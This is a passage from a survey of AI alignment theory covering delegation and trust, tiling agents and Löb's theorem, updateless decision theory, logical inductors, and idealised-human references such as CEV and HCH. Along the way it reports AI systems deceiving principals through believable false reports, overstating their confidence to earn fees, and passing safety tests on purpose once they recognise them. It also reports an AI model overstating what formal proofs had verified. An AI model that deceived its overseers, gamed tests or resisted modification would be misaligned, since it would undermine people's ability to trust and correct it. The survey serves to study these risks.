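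The proof turns any disagreement into a decision that the principal should not delegate. Suppose the principal, on learning that the AI has a certain set of beliefs and values, would prefer a to b, but the AI would choose b. Then there are two acts that have the same result if the AI has other beliefs or values, but if it has these, one leads to a and the other to b. Because the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, it treats this as a choice between a and b and picks b, so the principal loses by delegating. This construction requires the available acts to include every combination of the form "a if this happens, b if it doesn't". The theorem also requires that the principal strictly prefer some guaranteed outcome to another, and that an AI with no preference between two acts might choose either.

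The driver's test in the previous section was much easier to pass. An AI that valued a fast ticket at 3 and a cheap one at 1 passed it, although the traveller valued them at 2 and 1. Suppose the choice is instead between a cheap ticket and a voucher that has a 40% chance of becoming a fast ticket and is otherwise worthless. The traveller values the voucher at 0.8 and prefers the cheap ticket, but the AI values it at 1.2 and takes it. With enough different lotteries, almost any difference in how the AI and the traveller weigh time against money will change a choice.

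Shared values would not be enough either. Dorst and colleagues note that if an AI is certain of its own beliefs, preferring to delegate every decision to it is equivalent to satisfying Reflection, so the principal would have to be willing to adopt the AI's probabilities exactly. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment, and suggest that this may be why full automation is unwise even with a capable AI.

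### Delegating only some decisions

People rarely defer to anyone on everything. They trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about their finances, and they pay financial advisers whose fees they would prefer to avoid. Dorst and colleagues call this *local* deference, and it requires much less agreement than deferring on everything.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with bets on rain. A bet costs x and pays 1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely, and the AI's probability will be either 0.6 or 0.4. The principal considers the AI so overcautious that learning its probability is 0.6 would make the principal certain of rain, and learning it is 0.4 would make the principal certain of no rain. At prices between 0.4 and 0.6, the principal therefore expects the AI to accept the bet exactly when it will rain. At a price of 0.5, the principal expects to earn 0.25 on average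 by delegating and 0 by deciding alone. At any price outside that range, the AI chooses what the principal would have chosen.

Delegating therefore never leaves the principal worse off, at any price. But the principal and the AI still disagree about some bets. At a price of 0.9, a principal who had learned that the AI's probability was 0.6 would want to accept, and the AI would decline. This disagreement would rule out delegating every decision. It does no harm here because a principal who hadn't learned the AI's probability would have declined too.

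This is local total trust without Reflection, and it does not depend on modesty, since the AI may be certain of its own beliefs. Dorst and colleagues prove that anyone willing to delegate every decision about a question has total trust about that question, and they conjecture that the converse also holds.

Limiting the AI's decisions also allows its values to differ more from the principal's, because a difference matters only if it changes a choice. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, the principal can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, which earns 2 on average. The principal could instead leave the choice to an agent, such as an AI, that first learns one amount that is *not* in the box. If the agent shared the principal's values, it would leave the box shut whenever only −5 and 3 remained possible, and the principal's average would rise to 2.33.

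In the example, however, the agent also cares about opening boxes for its own sake. Half the time, opening is worth 4 extra points to it, and it opens every box. The other half, opening is worth 3 points less to it, and it opens the box only after ruling out −5. The agent's better information raises the principal's average by 0.33, but its misalignment lowers the average by 0.42, to 1.92, so the principal should decide alone. If opening were worth only half a point more or less to the agent, none of its decisions would change, and the principal would still average 2.33.

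A principal who must decide whether to delegate before knowing which problems will come up can average over the likely ones in the same way. The AI can be worse than the principal at some of these problems, as long as it is better on average.

### An AI with a wider reach

Delegating can also change which problems come up, because an AI may have options that the principal lacks. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of acts open to an agent its *reach*. When the AI's reach differs from the principal's, the principal has to compare their own results on the problems they would face with the AI's results on the problems it would face.

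To isolate this effect, they consider two agents with identical beliefs and values. Each receives a random box from those within its reach and opens it if the average payoff is zero or higher.

| Box | Possible payoffs, equally likely | Average if opened | Within reach of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | AI only |
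| 5 | Always 5 | 5 | AI only |

The principal earns 0.67 on average and the AI earns 1.9, so the principal would gain by delegating even if the AI charged a fee, as long as it was below 1.23. An AI that opened every box, including the third, would earn the principal 1.57. Herrmann and colleagues point out that it can even make sense to delegate to an agent trying to do as much harm as possible, if the worst option available to it is better than the principal's best.

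A wider reach can also make delegation much worse. If boxes 4 and 5 each lost 5 points, the principal would lose 1.93 points on average with the AI that opened everything. Herrmann and colleagues give manipulation as an example of an option an AI may have and a person may lack, and high-stakes automated negotiations as an example of a situation a person might never have faced.

### When the principal has been deceived

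All of these conditions concern what the principal believes, so an AI could satisfy them by giving the principal false beliefs. A check against the available data may not expose the deception.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a designer who knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores −1, and not treating scores 0. The designer gives an AI one more fact about each patient, which splits the patients into a group of 40% and a group of 60%. The AI must then report how common the need for treatment is in each group. Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. A misaligned AI can report that nobody in the smaller group needs it and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with everything the designer knows. If the designer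 believes the report, they will treat the whole larger group and expect an average score of 0.2 across all patients. The actual average is −0.6, which is worse than treating nobody.

Total trust also concerns the AI's beliefs, while a principal usually sees only its reports. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, separated beliefs from reports by telling a language model its true chance of success on each task. The model then reported high or low confidence to a simulated user, and earned a fee whenever the user delegated. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, the same incentives raised its overconfidence from about 10 percentage points to 19.

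A defender of the delegation view can reply that an AI is aligned when the principal *should* prefer its decisions, which depends on what the principal has good reason to believe. A designer who accepts a report only because it fits the data has no good reason to think it isn't false. Suppose the designer knows that the extra fact separates the people who need treatment from those who don't, but not which group is which. Using an honest AI would then give a score of 0.4 and using a misaligned one −0.6, so the designer should use the AI only if it is more than 60% likely to be honest.

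The same reply applies to trust based on tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes 1,000 safety tests. Its developers initially think it is 50% likely to be misaligned. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time, in tests and in use alike, then passing every test cuts the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognises tests would pass them all on purpose. If the developers are sure that a misaligned assistant would do this, the probability stays at 50%. Developers who relied on the first calculation would want to delegate to the assistant, but they would be justified only if they could rule out that a misaligned assistant would pass on purpose.

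The reply preserves the definition, but a verdict of "aligned" is then only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and even a careful principal can be wrong. Seeing through the deception doesn't recover everything that was lost, either. In the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, a user who took the model's exaggerated reports at face value lost 68% of what they would have gained from an honest AI. About 71% of that loss would remain even for a user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated, because the reports no longer distinguished well between tasks it could do and tasks it could not.

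A principal can instead limit how much damage a false report could do. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the designer controls which facts about patients the AI receives. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI receives only a fact that separates 1% of patients from the rest, no believable lie can cause more than 1% of patients to get treatment they don't need. But an honest AI can then help only that 1%. The protection is also weaker when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. If half need it, a lie that fits the data can lead the designer to treat either the 1% or the other 99%.

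Better tests are another option. If an AI cannot tell a test from real use, it has to behave the same way in both, and a misaligned AI risks exposing itself whenever it misbehaves. One that misbehaved 5% of the time would have a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models this situation and finds that the threat of further tests also gives even a misaligned AI a reason to behave well most of the time. Both benefits depend on the AI not recognising the tests, but Kovařík and colleagues cite cases in which deployed language models have recognised them.

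## Trusting an agent whose actions cannot be predicted

A principal who has good reason to trust an AI today must also consider what it may become. If the AI can edit its own program or build another AI, its decisions may pass to an untested successor. The AI then becomes a principal itself, since it has to judge whether the successor will serve its goals. A more capable successor will act in ways the AI cannot foresee, just as Deep Blue made moves its programmers could not foresee.

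MIRI's researchers treat this situation as a test for any theory of trust. Their *Vingean principle* requires trust in an agent to rest on the agent's general properties rather than on predictions of its actions. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists this kind of reasoning, under the name Vingean reflection, among MIRI's research problems.

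The principle limits what a formal proof may mention. A parent agent may prove statements about every action its successor could take, such as "the successor acts only when it has proved the action safe". It could establish this by checking that the successor's motors start only when they receive a valid proof. The principle rules out simulating the successor to find out which action it will take, because a parent that could do so would not need a smarter successor.

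### Tiling agents and Löb's theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave the problem its first detailed formal treatment in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property *tiles* if an agent that has it would not choose to change it in itself or its successors, so the property repeats from one agent to the next. The paper's agents reason by proof because, as Yudkowsky explains in its announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the risk of disaster should not build up with each self-modification. If every modification carried an independent 1% risk, 100 of them would carry a 63% risk. A proof adds no such risk at each step, provided its axioms are true.

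In simplified form, the agent takes an action only if it can prove, from the axioms of some theory T, that the action is safe. Suppose it considers building a successor that uses the same theory and the same rule. By inspecting the design, the parent can prove:

- If the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.

To approve the successor, it needs to prove something slightly different:

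- If the successor takes an action, then the action is safe.

The missing step is from "T proves that this is safe" to "this is safe". A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that T cannot justify this step, even though the parent relies on T for all its own decisions.

For a statement φ, □φ means "T proves φ". By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Logicians can construct such self-referring sentences in any theory that includes basic arithmetic.

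1. If T proves L, it also proves the equivalent statement □L → φ. It proves □L too, because it can check its own proof of L. So it proves φ. T can carry out this whole argument itself, and therefore proves □L → □φ.
2. Suppose T also proves □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this gives □L → φ.
3. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
4. Since T proves L, it also proves □L.
5. Steps 2 and 4 together give φ.

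Let φ be "setting off this bomb is safe". If T could prove that φ is true whenever T proves it, T would also prove φ, and an agent using T would be willing to set off the bomb. If T could prove the same about the safety of every action, it would prove that every action is safe.

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let T+1 be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. A parent that uses T+1 can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T+1. Each successor therefore has to use a weaker theory than its parent, and a line that starts with T+100 reaches T after at most 100 successors. Replacing 100 with an infinite ordinal, a number that extends counting beyond the finite numbers, does not help, because any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

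The successors also lose mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and every strategy eventually wins. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, can prove this for hydras of any one given height, but not for all heights at once. Adding the assumption that Peano arithmetic's proofs are reliable makes the general statement provable. A parent with the stronger theory would therefore know things that its successor could never work out, which is the opposite of what a self-improving AI is trying to achieve.

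### Two repairs and what they cost

Some obvious repairs fail for the same reason as the original design. For example, suppose the agent may take an action if the action is safe or if T proves that the action meets this same condition. T can then prove that if the condition is provable, it holds. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action meets the condition, so the rule allows all actions, including unsafe ones.

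Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two repairs that work mathematically. The first uses an infinite series of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, all at least as strong as T. Each theory Tₙ implies that whatever the next one proves is true, provided that n passes a test, such as "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is the standard set theory used as a foundation for mathematics. T can be used to check any particular number, but not to prove that all numbers pass. This limit is necessary because a theory that could prove that all numbers pass could also prove that its own theorems are true, which would make it inconsistent. The drawback is that T₀ proves that some number fails the test, so an agent using T₀ would conclude that ZF contains a contradiction, which almost no mathematician believes.

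The second repair adds an unspecified number k to a single theory. If k is greater than zero, the theory accepts its own proofs after replacing k with k − 1. When the successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for at least k − 1. A mathematician outside the theory can see that k may be arbitrarily large, so the guarantee need never run out. The agent does not know this, and it is unclear what k would represent in the agent's beliefs.

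Neither theory is a plausible set of beliefs for a real AI, and Yudkowsky conceded in his announcement that the paper is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He defended the work by comparing it to a method for playing perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a method is far from Deep Blue, but he argued that anyone who could not describe even that method would have had no hope of building Deep Blue. A commenter replied that a future AI might fit any of ten billion equally likely models, so work on one of them would probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that formalising one model lets people say exactly what is wrong with it.

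The commenter was right about this particular model. Today's leading AI systems are trained neural networks, which do not choose their actions by searching for proofs. But Yudkowsky's answer also has some support. The 2013 paper named agents that reason with probabilities as a major unsolved case, and later researchers worked on the problem for such agents.

### Trust as having no wish to modify

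Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this fact in *Understanding Trust* to prove tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They define one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity, the first would not prefer to modify the second. Trust in this sense is always relative to a list of possible modifications. They apply the definition to four pairings.

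| Who trusts | Whom | What the trust would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | An AI keeps its safeguards when it could remove them from itself or its successors |
| Any agent | Any agent | A way of making decisions does not recommend its own replacement |
| Human | AI | People have good reason to leave the AI's decisions alone |
| AI | Human | The AI does not interfere when people want to change it or shut it down |

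The second pairing is a demanding test of rationality that some well-known theories fail. In *Newcomb's problem*, a reliable predictor offers an agent two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because the choice can no longer change their contents, so an agent that follows it usually leaves with $1,000. If the same agent could modify itself before the prediction, it would make itself take only the second box.

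Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT), first published in 2009, is meant to remove the wish for such changes. It recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying, so most decision theories recommend refusing. UDT recommends paying, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $45 on average and refusing was worth nothing.

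### A short proof that leaves nothing to trust

The later version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy in a single step:

π\* = the policy π that maximises E(u | π\* = π),

where u is the agent's utility and E is its expectation before it observes anything.

Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart that modifies nothing. Suppose a robot could resolder its circuits today so that it will turn left tomorrow. It could instead pretend to resolder them, in a way no observer could detect, and still turn left tomorrow. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is *fair*, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, so the pretence is exactly as good as the real modification.

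This proof violates the Vingean principle. UDT 1.1 compares tables that list an action for every situation, so it has already made the later decisions it "trusts". For a chess program, the table would need a move for every position. Demski and colleagues call the result unsatisfying for this reason, and add that nobody could build a powerful agent this way, because a realistic agent has to do new thinking in new situations.

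### Trusting decisions that have not been made yet

The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. When it observes o, it takes the action a that maximises E(u | π\*(o) = a), while remaining uncertain about what it will do in other situations. This is closer to what the Vingean principle requires, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself.

Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. The agent receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks that it presses red in the other round with probability q, green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars and red is worth 5q dollars, so it presses red whenever q is above two-thirds. An agent stuck pressing red would like to modify itself, so UDT 1.0 does not tile without some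 further assumption.

Demski and colleagues first try an assumption that rules out such traps. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own action in the same situation. The agent then cannot strictly prefer a self-modifying action. By fairness, the version of its policy that only pretends to modify is equally good overall, so the agent must judge the pretence to be at least as good as the modification.

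The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption. The agent trusts itself because of what the paper calls "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

Demski and colleagues therefore prove a third theorem, in which the agent reasons about its own decision rule. They allow only modifications that determine one other decision and do not trigger further modifications. Suppose a booking AI could rewrite itself on Monday so that it is certain to book the fast train on Tuesday. In the proof, they compare this rewrite with leaving Tuesday's decision alone.

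1. The rewrite is worth exactly as much as pretending to do it on Monday and then booking the fast train on Tuesday anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible combination of an action on Monday and a booking on Tuesday.
3. The AI expects its decision rule to do at least as well as that on Tuesday, although it does not know which train the rule will select.
4. The AI knows that it will follow this rule on Tuesday, so it expects to gain nothing from the rewrite.

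This argument satisfies the Vingean principle, because the AI knows what kind of procedure will produce Tuesday's booking without knowing the booking.

The third step is the weak one. A chess program might estimate a 70% chance of winning with whatever move its next search selects, but a 75% chance with a particular move it has already found. Because the search might not select that move or a better one, the program would do better, by its own estimates, to commit to the move in advance. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the agent's estimate for "whatever I choose" to be at least as high as its estimate for the best specific choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and admit that it comes close to violating the Vingean principle. The theorem requires a belief about the value of each decision, which is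 much more precise than an observer's general belief that Deep Blue will win the game.

### Agents with limited computing power

The chess program's two estimates disagree because it has not finished its calculation. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty because it assumes that an ideal reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical inductors* in 2016 to deal with it. The probabilities that a logical inductor gives to mathematical statements work like prices in a market where traders buy and sell bets on those statements. The defining condition is that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses. For example, if there is no quick way to predict a distant digit of π, the inductor will eventually give each possible value a probability of about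 10%, and will revise this once it has computed the digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own future beliefs. It gives a statement a probability of roughly p or more, conditional on its later giving that statement a probability above p. It can do this without calculating the later probability, as the Vingean principle requires.

Sam Eisenstat used logical inductors to prove a limited tiling result about decisions. Under certain assumptions, an agent will in the long run stop expecting to gain by handing a fixed number of its decisions to another algorithm. But the result requires that the agent can easily compute the other algorithm's choices, so it doesn't cover the successors for which the Vingean principle matters.

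Updateless decision theory (UDT) fits poorly with logical inductors. UDT follows the plan that the agent would have made at the start, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and a plan based on them may be terrible. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it has learned unless it has a good reason not to. In the coin example, suppose the coin is biased and the agent sees some practice tosses. If the predictor's payment depends only on what the agent would do after seeing those particular results, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay only if it is below 10/11. But if the payment depends on what the agent would do after every possible set of results, the agent should ignore the results it saw. Nobody has yet shown how to make a logical inductor reason this way about the results of its own thinking.

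Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), removes a different simplification, the first paper's assumption that self-modifying actions are a separate class and always have their intended effect. The new paper allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's later thinking, which Demski regards as an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the weak step in the third theorem. It shows that an agent that underestimates its own later choices by at most ε expects to gain at most ε by modifying itself. In the chess example, ε is 0.05. For agents that face the same kinds of decision many times and learn from the results, the paper argues that the average expected gain from self-modification falls to zero over time. This argument does not require the agents to know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

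An average that falls to zero still allows occasional failures, and even one is too many if the modification cannot be undone. If the agent wanted to modify itself only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would do so 1,000 times in the first million rounds, and the average would still shrink towards zero.

The paper's argument requires further assumptions. One version requires the agent's choices in different situations to be statistically independent. Another drops this requirement, but the agent has to keep trying every relevant combination of actions, although less and less often. It doesn't have to try the self-modifications themselves, but some ordinary actions are also too dangerous to try even once. In all versions, each modification changes only one decision, and the agent's successor uses the same logical inductor as the agent. The paper notes that if the successor had its own inductor,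 a central step of the argument would need a new proof.

### Human progress and AI progress as two logical inductors

People and AI systems do not share one set of beliefs, so modelling a human paired with an AI requires two logical inductors. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and wants to model something closer to the work of leading AI companies. One inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, the other represents the progress of AI, and Demski asks when the first should trust the second.

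A model in which human beliefs improve over time suits questions people cannot yet answer, including moral ones. People who train an AI give it feedback about right and wrong while still uncertain themselves. In the two-inductor model, their present judgement is an early estimate, and they can ask whether the AI's estimate deserves more weight. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem about self-trust covers only an inductor's trust in its own future beliefs. The AI's inductor may have learned from different evidence, so people need a separate reason to trust it.

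In 2026, Demski and Anson Berns translated Dorst and colleagues' results on total trust to logical inductors, which gave them an abstract criterion for when an AI deserves trust. They then examined concrete proposals for building an AI that would meet it. Demski concentrated on showing that some proposals work, and Berns on showing that others fail.

They did most of the mathematics in conversation with the language model Claude Opus 4.8, and Demski asked it to verify everything in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A proof that passes this check is correct, but the formal statement it proves may differ from the English description of the result. Demski had not read the Lean proofs or the formal statements when releasing the material. Instead, Demski questioned the AI about whether the formal statements matched the English descriptions, and several times found large gaps between what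 it had claimed and what Lean had verified.

The newer results are harder to check than those of 2025. *Understanding Trust* calls its theorems sketches, but it prints the assumptions and short proofs, so a reader can check each step. For the newer results, Demski and Berns have released chat transcripts, summaries and recordings of their meetings, but not a finished paper. Demski warns that some of this material may be worthless AI-generated text. At the time of the release, he was rewriting the results by hand and expected a rough draft to take at least a few more weeks.

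Demski also lists several ways the model falls short of reality, even if all the proofs are right. Its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and ignore the considerations that led to updateless decision theory. This gives up some of what the earlier papers sought, since an agent that takes both boxes would modify itself if it could do so before the prediction. The model also leaves out self-fulfilling predictions. For example, an AI's forecast that a bank will fail might lead customers to withdraw their money and cause the failure. Finally, the model covers only which goal people should train an AI to pursue, and doesn't show that a network trained this way would adopt that goal.

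### Does "no wish to modify" mean that an AI tracks its reference?

The answer depends heavily on which modifications are possible. In the earlier example, the traveller's booking AI always chooses the fast train. If meetings and holidays are equally common, its bookings are worth 7.5 on average by the traveller's scores. If the only available change would make the AI always book the cheap train, the average would drop to 5.5, so the traveller does not want to modify the AI and "trusts" it. If the traveller could change the rule for holidays alone, the average would rise to 8.5, and the traveller would no longer trust the AI even though it had not changed.

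Once the traveller can change the booking separately in each situation, not wanting to modify the AI amounts to thinking that the AI has zero regret. With a long enough list of modifications, Demski and colleagues' definition is therefore close to the earlier conditions on regret and delegation. It also has the same weakness as the delegation view, because people with false beliefs about an AI may not want to change it.

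An AI's trust in its own successors is even weaker evidence of alignment. The booking AI that works to earn the railway's commission has reason to build successors that also seek the commission, so its values could pass unchanged to every successor without ever matching the traveller's. The three theorems of 2025 all concern an agent and its own later decisions, with the utility function and initial beliefs held fixed. They help preserve a good relation between an AI and its reference once somebody has established it.

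Even then, the theorems show only that the agent has no *strict* preference for changing itself. If people care about a safeguard that makes no difference to anything the AI values, the AI may be indifferent between keeping and removing it, and the theorems allow it to do either.

Very little of the mathematics applies directly to a trained network. The third theorem requires an agent that maximises expected utility and knows that it does. Nobody can write down a large language model's decision rule in this form, and there is no reason to think that the model knows it. The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single decision, while further training adjusts a network's weights and can change its behaviour in every situation at once. Logical inductors are a less demanding model, since they begin with poor beliefs and improve. But their guarantees mostly apply in the long run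 and do not establish when a particular AI will deserve trust. Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they can offer significant practical advice.

The definition of trust is more useful to developers than the proofs are. Developers can list the changes they are able to make to a model, such as retraining it or removing its access to a tool, and ask whether they expect each one to help. They can also test the fourth pairing, in which an AI trusts people, by giving a model the chance to interfere with its own modification or shutdown, although the model may behave well only because it recognises the test.

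Yudkowsky's argument about accumulating risk also applies to neural networks. Suppose that each model helps to train the next, and that each handover has an independent 2% chance of losing some property that people care about. After 35 handovers, the property is more likely to have been lost than kept. Testing each new model can lower the 2%, but the total risk will still grow with the number of handovers unless there is a reason to expect the property to survive all of them together.

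## Using an idealised human as the reference

Demski's model of human progress as a logical inductor treats people's present moral judgements as early estimates that more thought would improve. Some researchers conclude that an AI should track the improved judgements, meaning whatever people would endorse after careful thought with good information. *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on Arbital, expresses this view as a formula. The value U of a possible world w is

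U(w) = the rating a person would give w after ideal reflection,

and the AI should choose the action with the highest expected U.

The person doesn't have to know U or be able to write it down, which avoids the literalism that makes instructions a poor reference. But nobody can look U up, and its content depends on what counts as ideal reflection. The best-known attempts to define ideal reflection are by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

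### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. If Fred knew where the diamond was, he would ask for box B, and Yudkowsky calls this better-informed choice Fred's *volition*.

The full proposal applies this to everyone. Humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky includes the last condition because people learn from one another, so a forecast of each person reflecting alone would leave out much of what improves them. The condition about character can overrule a firm decision. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that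 hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

Yudkowsky names three things that make such a forecast less reliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred's later wishes depend on chance events. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might not understand the wishes of a far more intelligent Fred.

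The AI acts only where people's volitions agree, but a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. In Yudkowsky's example, humanity's distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, though it may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If the forecast becomes too chaotic, the AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

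Yudkowsky intended all this as a starting procedure, which could replace itself with whatever procedure people wanted. In the same essay, he doubted the rules about agreement, because if changing the procedure required wide agreement, a mistake in the first version could be almost impossible to remove. He therefore reclassified those rules as optional features of a good future, which the starting procedure might not include.

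Checking the result is also difficult. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But an American from 1800 shown the year 2000 would have been horrified by some of it, including changes that people now regard as moral progress. A present-day judge's horror would therefore be weak evidence that the prediction was wrong, and a judge's approval could be equally mistaken. Yudkowsky leaves open whether the plan needs such a judge.

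### A definition with an unlimited computer

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) provides a formula that a computer could in principle evaluate, which Yudkowsky's essay does not. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find the right goal instead of writing the goal out.

The definition uses a mathematical model H of one person's brain and an idealised computer T with unlimited speed and memory. In the hypothetical situation, H uses T for as long as H likes and then outputs a number. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. H could use T to build a pleasant place to live, create colleagues, and simulate worlds like Earth. H could then find the AI in one of those worlds, watch what it does, and output a high number only if the AI behaves well.

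No real computer could run this computation. In the discussion of Christiano's post *Formalizing value extrapolation*, defenders reply that the AI only has to reason about its likely result. People can already judge that H would give a low number to a world full of torture, so an AI that reasons as well as people should be able to reach the same conclusion.

A critic in that discussion gives a case where this reply may fail. Suppose the definition identifies H by a cryptographic hash of a brain scan, a short code that matches only that scan. People would still expect H to dislike torture, because they know what H is supposed to represent. But an AI that couldn't recover the scan from the code couldn't reach this conclusion from the definition alone. A precise definition therefore doesn't ensure that an AI can work out even its most obvious consequences. One suggested remedy is for the AI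 to ask people about H, but the critic doubts that an AI with no usable model of a human would know what to ask.

Other objections concern what would happen to H. Someone with unlimited computing power and no company might go mad, lose interest in the task, or develop values that the original person would reject. H would realise that the situation is hypothetical, and might then care more about hypothetical people than real ones. If human values are largely selfish, H might direct the AI to benefit H instead of the person whose brain was scanned. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* adds that the definition doesn't explain how to idealise human values, which is the hardest part, but leaves that to a simulated person.

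Christiano claimed only that the definition was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible results if an AI pursued it without restriction, not that it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. Christiano later proposed a version that relies on people who will actually live in the future the AI brings about. Present people would pass the question on to them through a chain of delegation. An AI should find such people easier to predict than a person with an infinite computer. But they might hide a mistake in their own past if reporting it would lead the AI to choose a future in which they would never exist.

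### HCH

In 2016, Christiano described a third idealisation, which uses ordinary people working for ordinary lengths of time. In it, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can thus consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano named the arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Suppose someone asks Hugh to prove a difficult theorem. He can't, but he sees that he could if he had three simpler results, so he asks the machine to prove those. Each copy of Hugh that receives one either proves it or splits it again. Each copy returns its answer to the Hugh who asked for it, and the original Hugh combines the three results to prove the theorem.

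For the definition to work, Hugh has to pass on smaller questions than he receives. If he passed every question on unchanged, any answer would satisfy the definition, because the machine's answer would only have to equal itself. An answer would also satisfy the definition if it manipulated everyone who read it into repeating it. HCH therefore specifies a single result only if Hugh's way of working rules out such loops.

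If each Hugh can ask ten questions and think for a day, a tree with ten levels contains about 1.1 billion Hughs and 3 million years of thought. In a discussion of the idea, one participant guessed that this would be roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but said most people were less optimistic. Errors are a serious obstacle. If each Hugh makes a mistake 1% of the time and needs all ten answers from below to be right, a tree with three levels gives the right answer 33% of the time, and a tree with four levels does so about once in 70,000 tries. Hugh therefore has to cross-check the answers he receives or combine them in ways that tolerate some mistakes.

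A trained version replaces perfect imitation with prediction. One model learns to predict Hugh's answers when he works alone, a second learns to predict his answers when he can consult the first, and so on. The system cannot be more capable than the prediction method it uses. Christiano was unsure whether it would reach that limit and whether it would keep reflecting Hugh's judgement.

| Proposal | Held fixed | Idealised | What could be computed |
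|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The minds of everyone alive at the start, and the first version of the procedure | Knowledge, speed of thought, character and shared experience | No algorithm exists, so an AI would have to estimate the result from a model of human minds |
| Christiano's 2012 definition | A model of one brain, and the computer it uses | Time and computing power, both unlimited | An AI could reason about the output but not run the process |
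| HCH | How one person answers a question in a limited time | The number of copies and the accuracy of each | A tree with a few levels, with a trained model in place of perfect copies |

### Following one path through the tree

No one could run a billion copies of Hugh to find out whether HCH would approve of an AI's action. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes *debate*, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides who wins. This offers a way to examine a small part of the tree.

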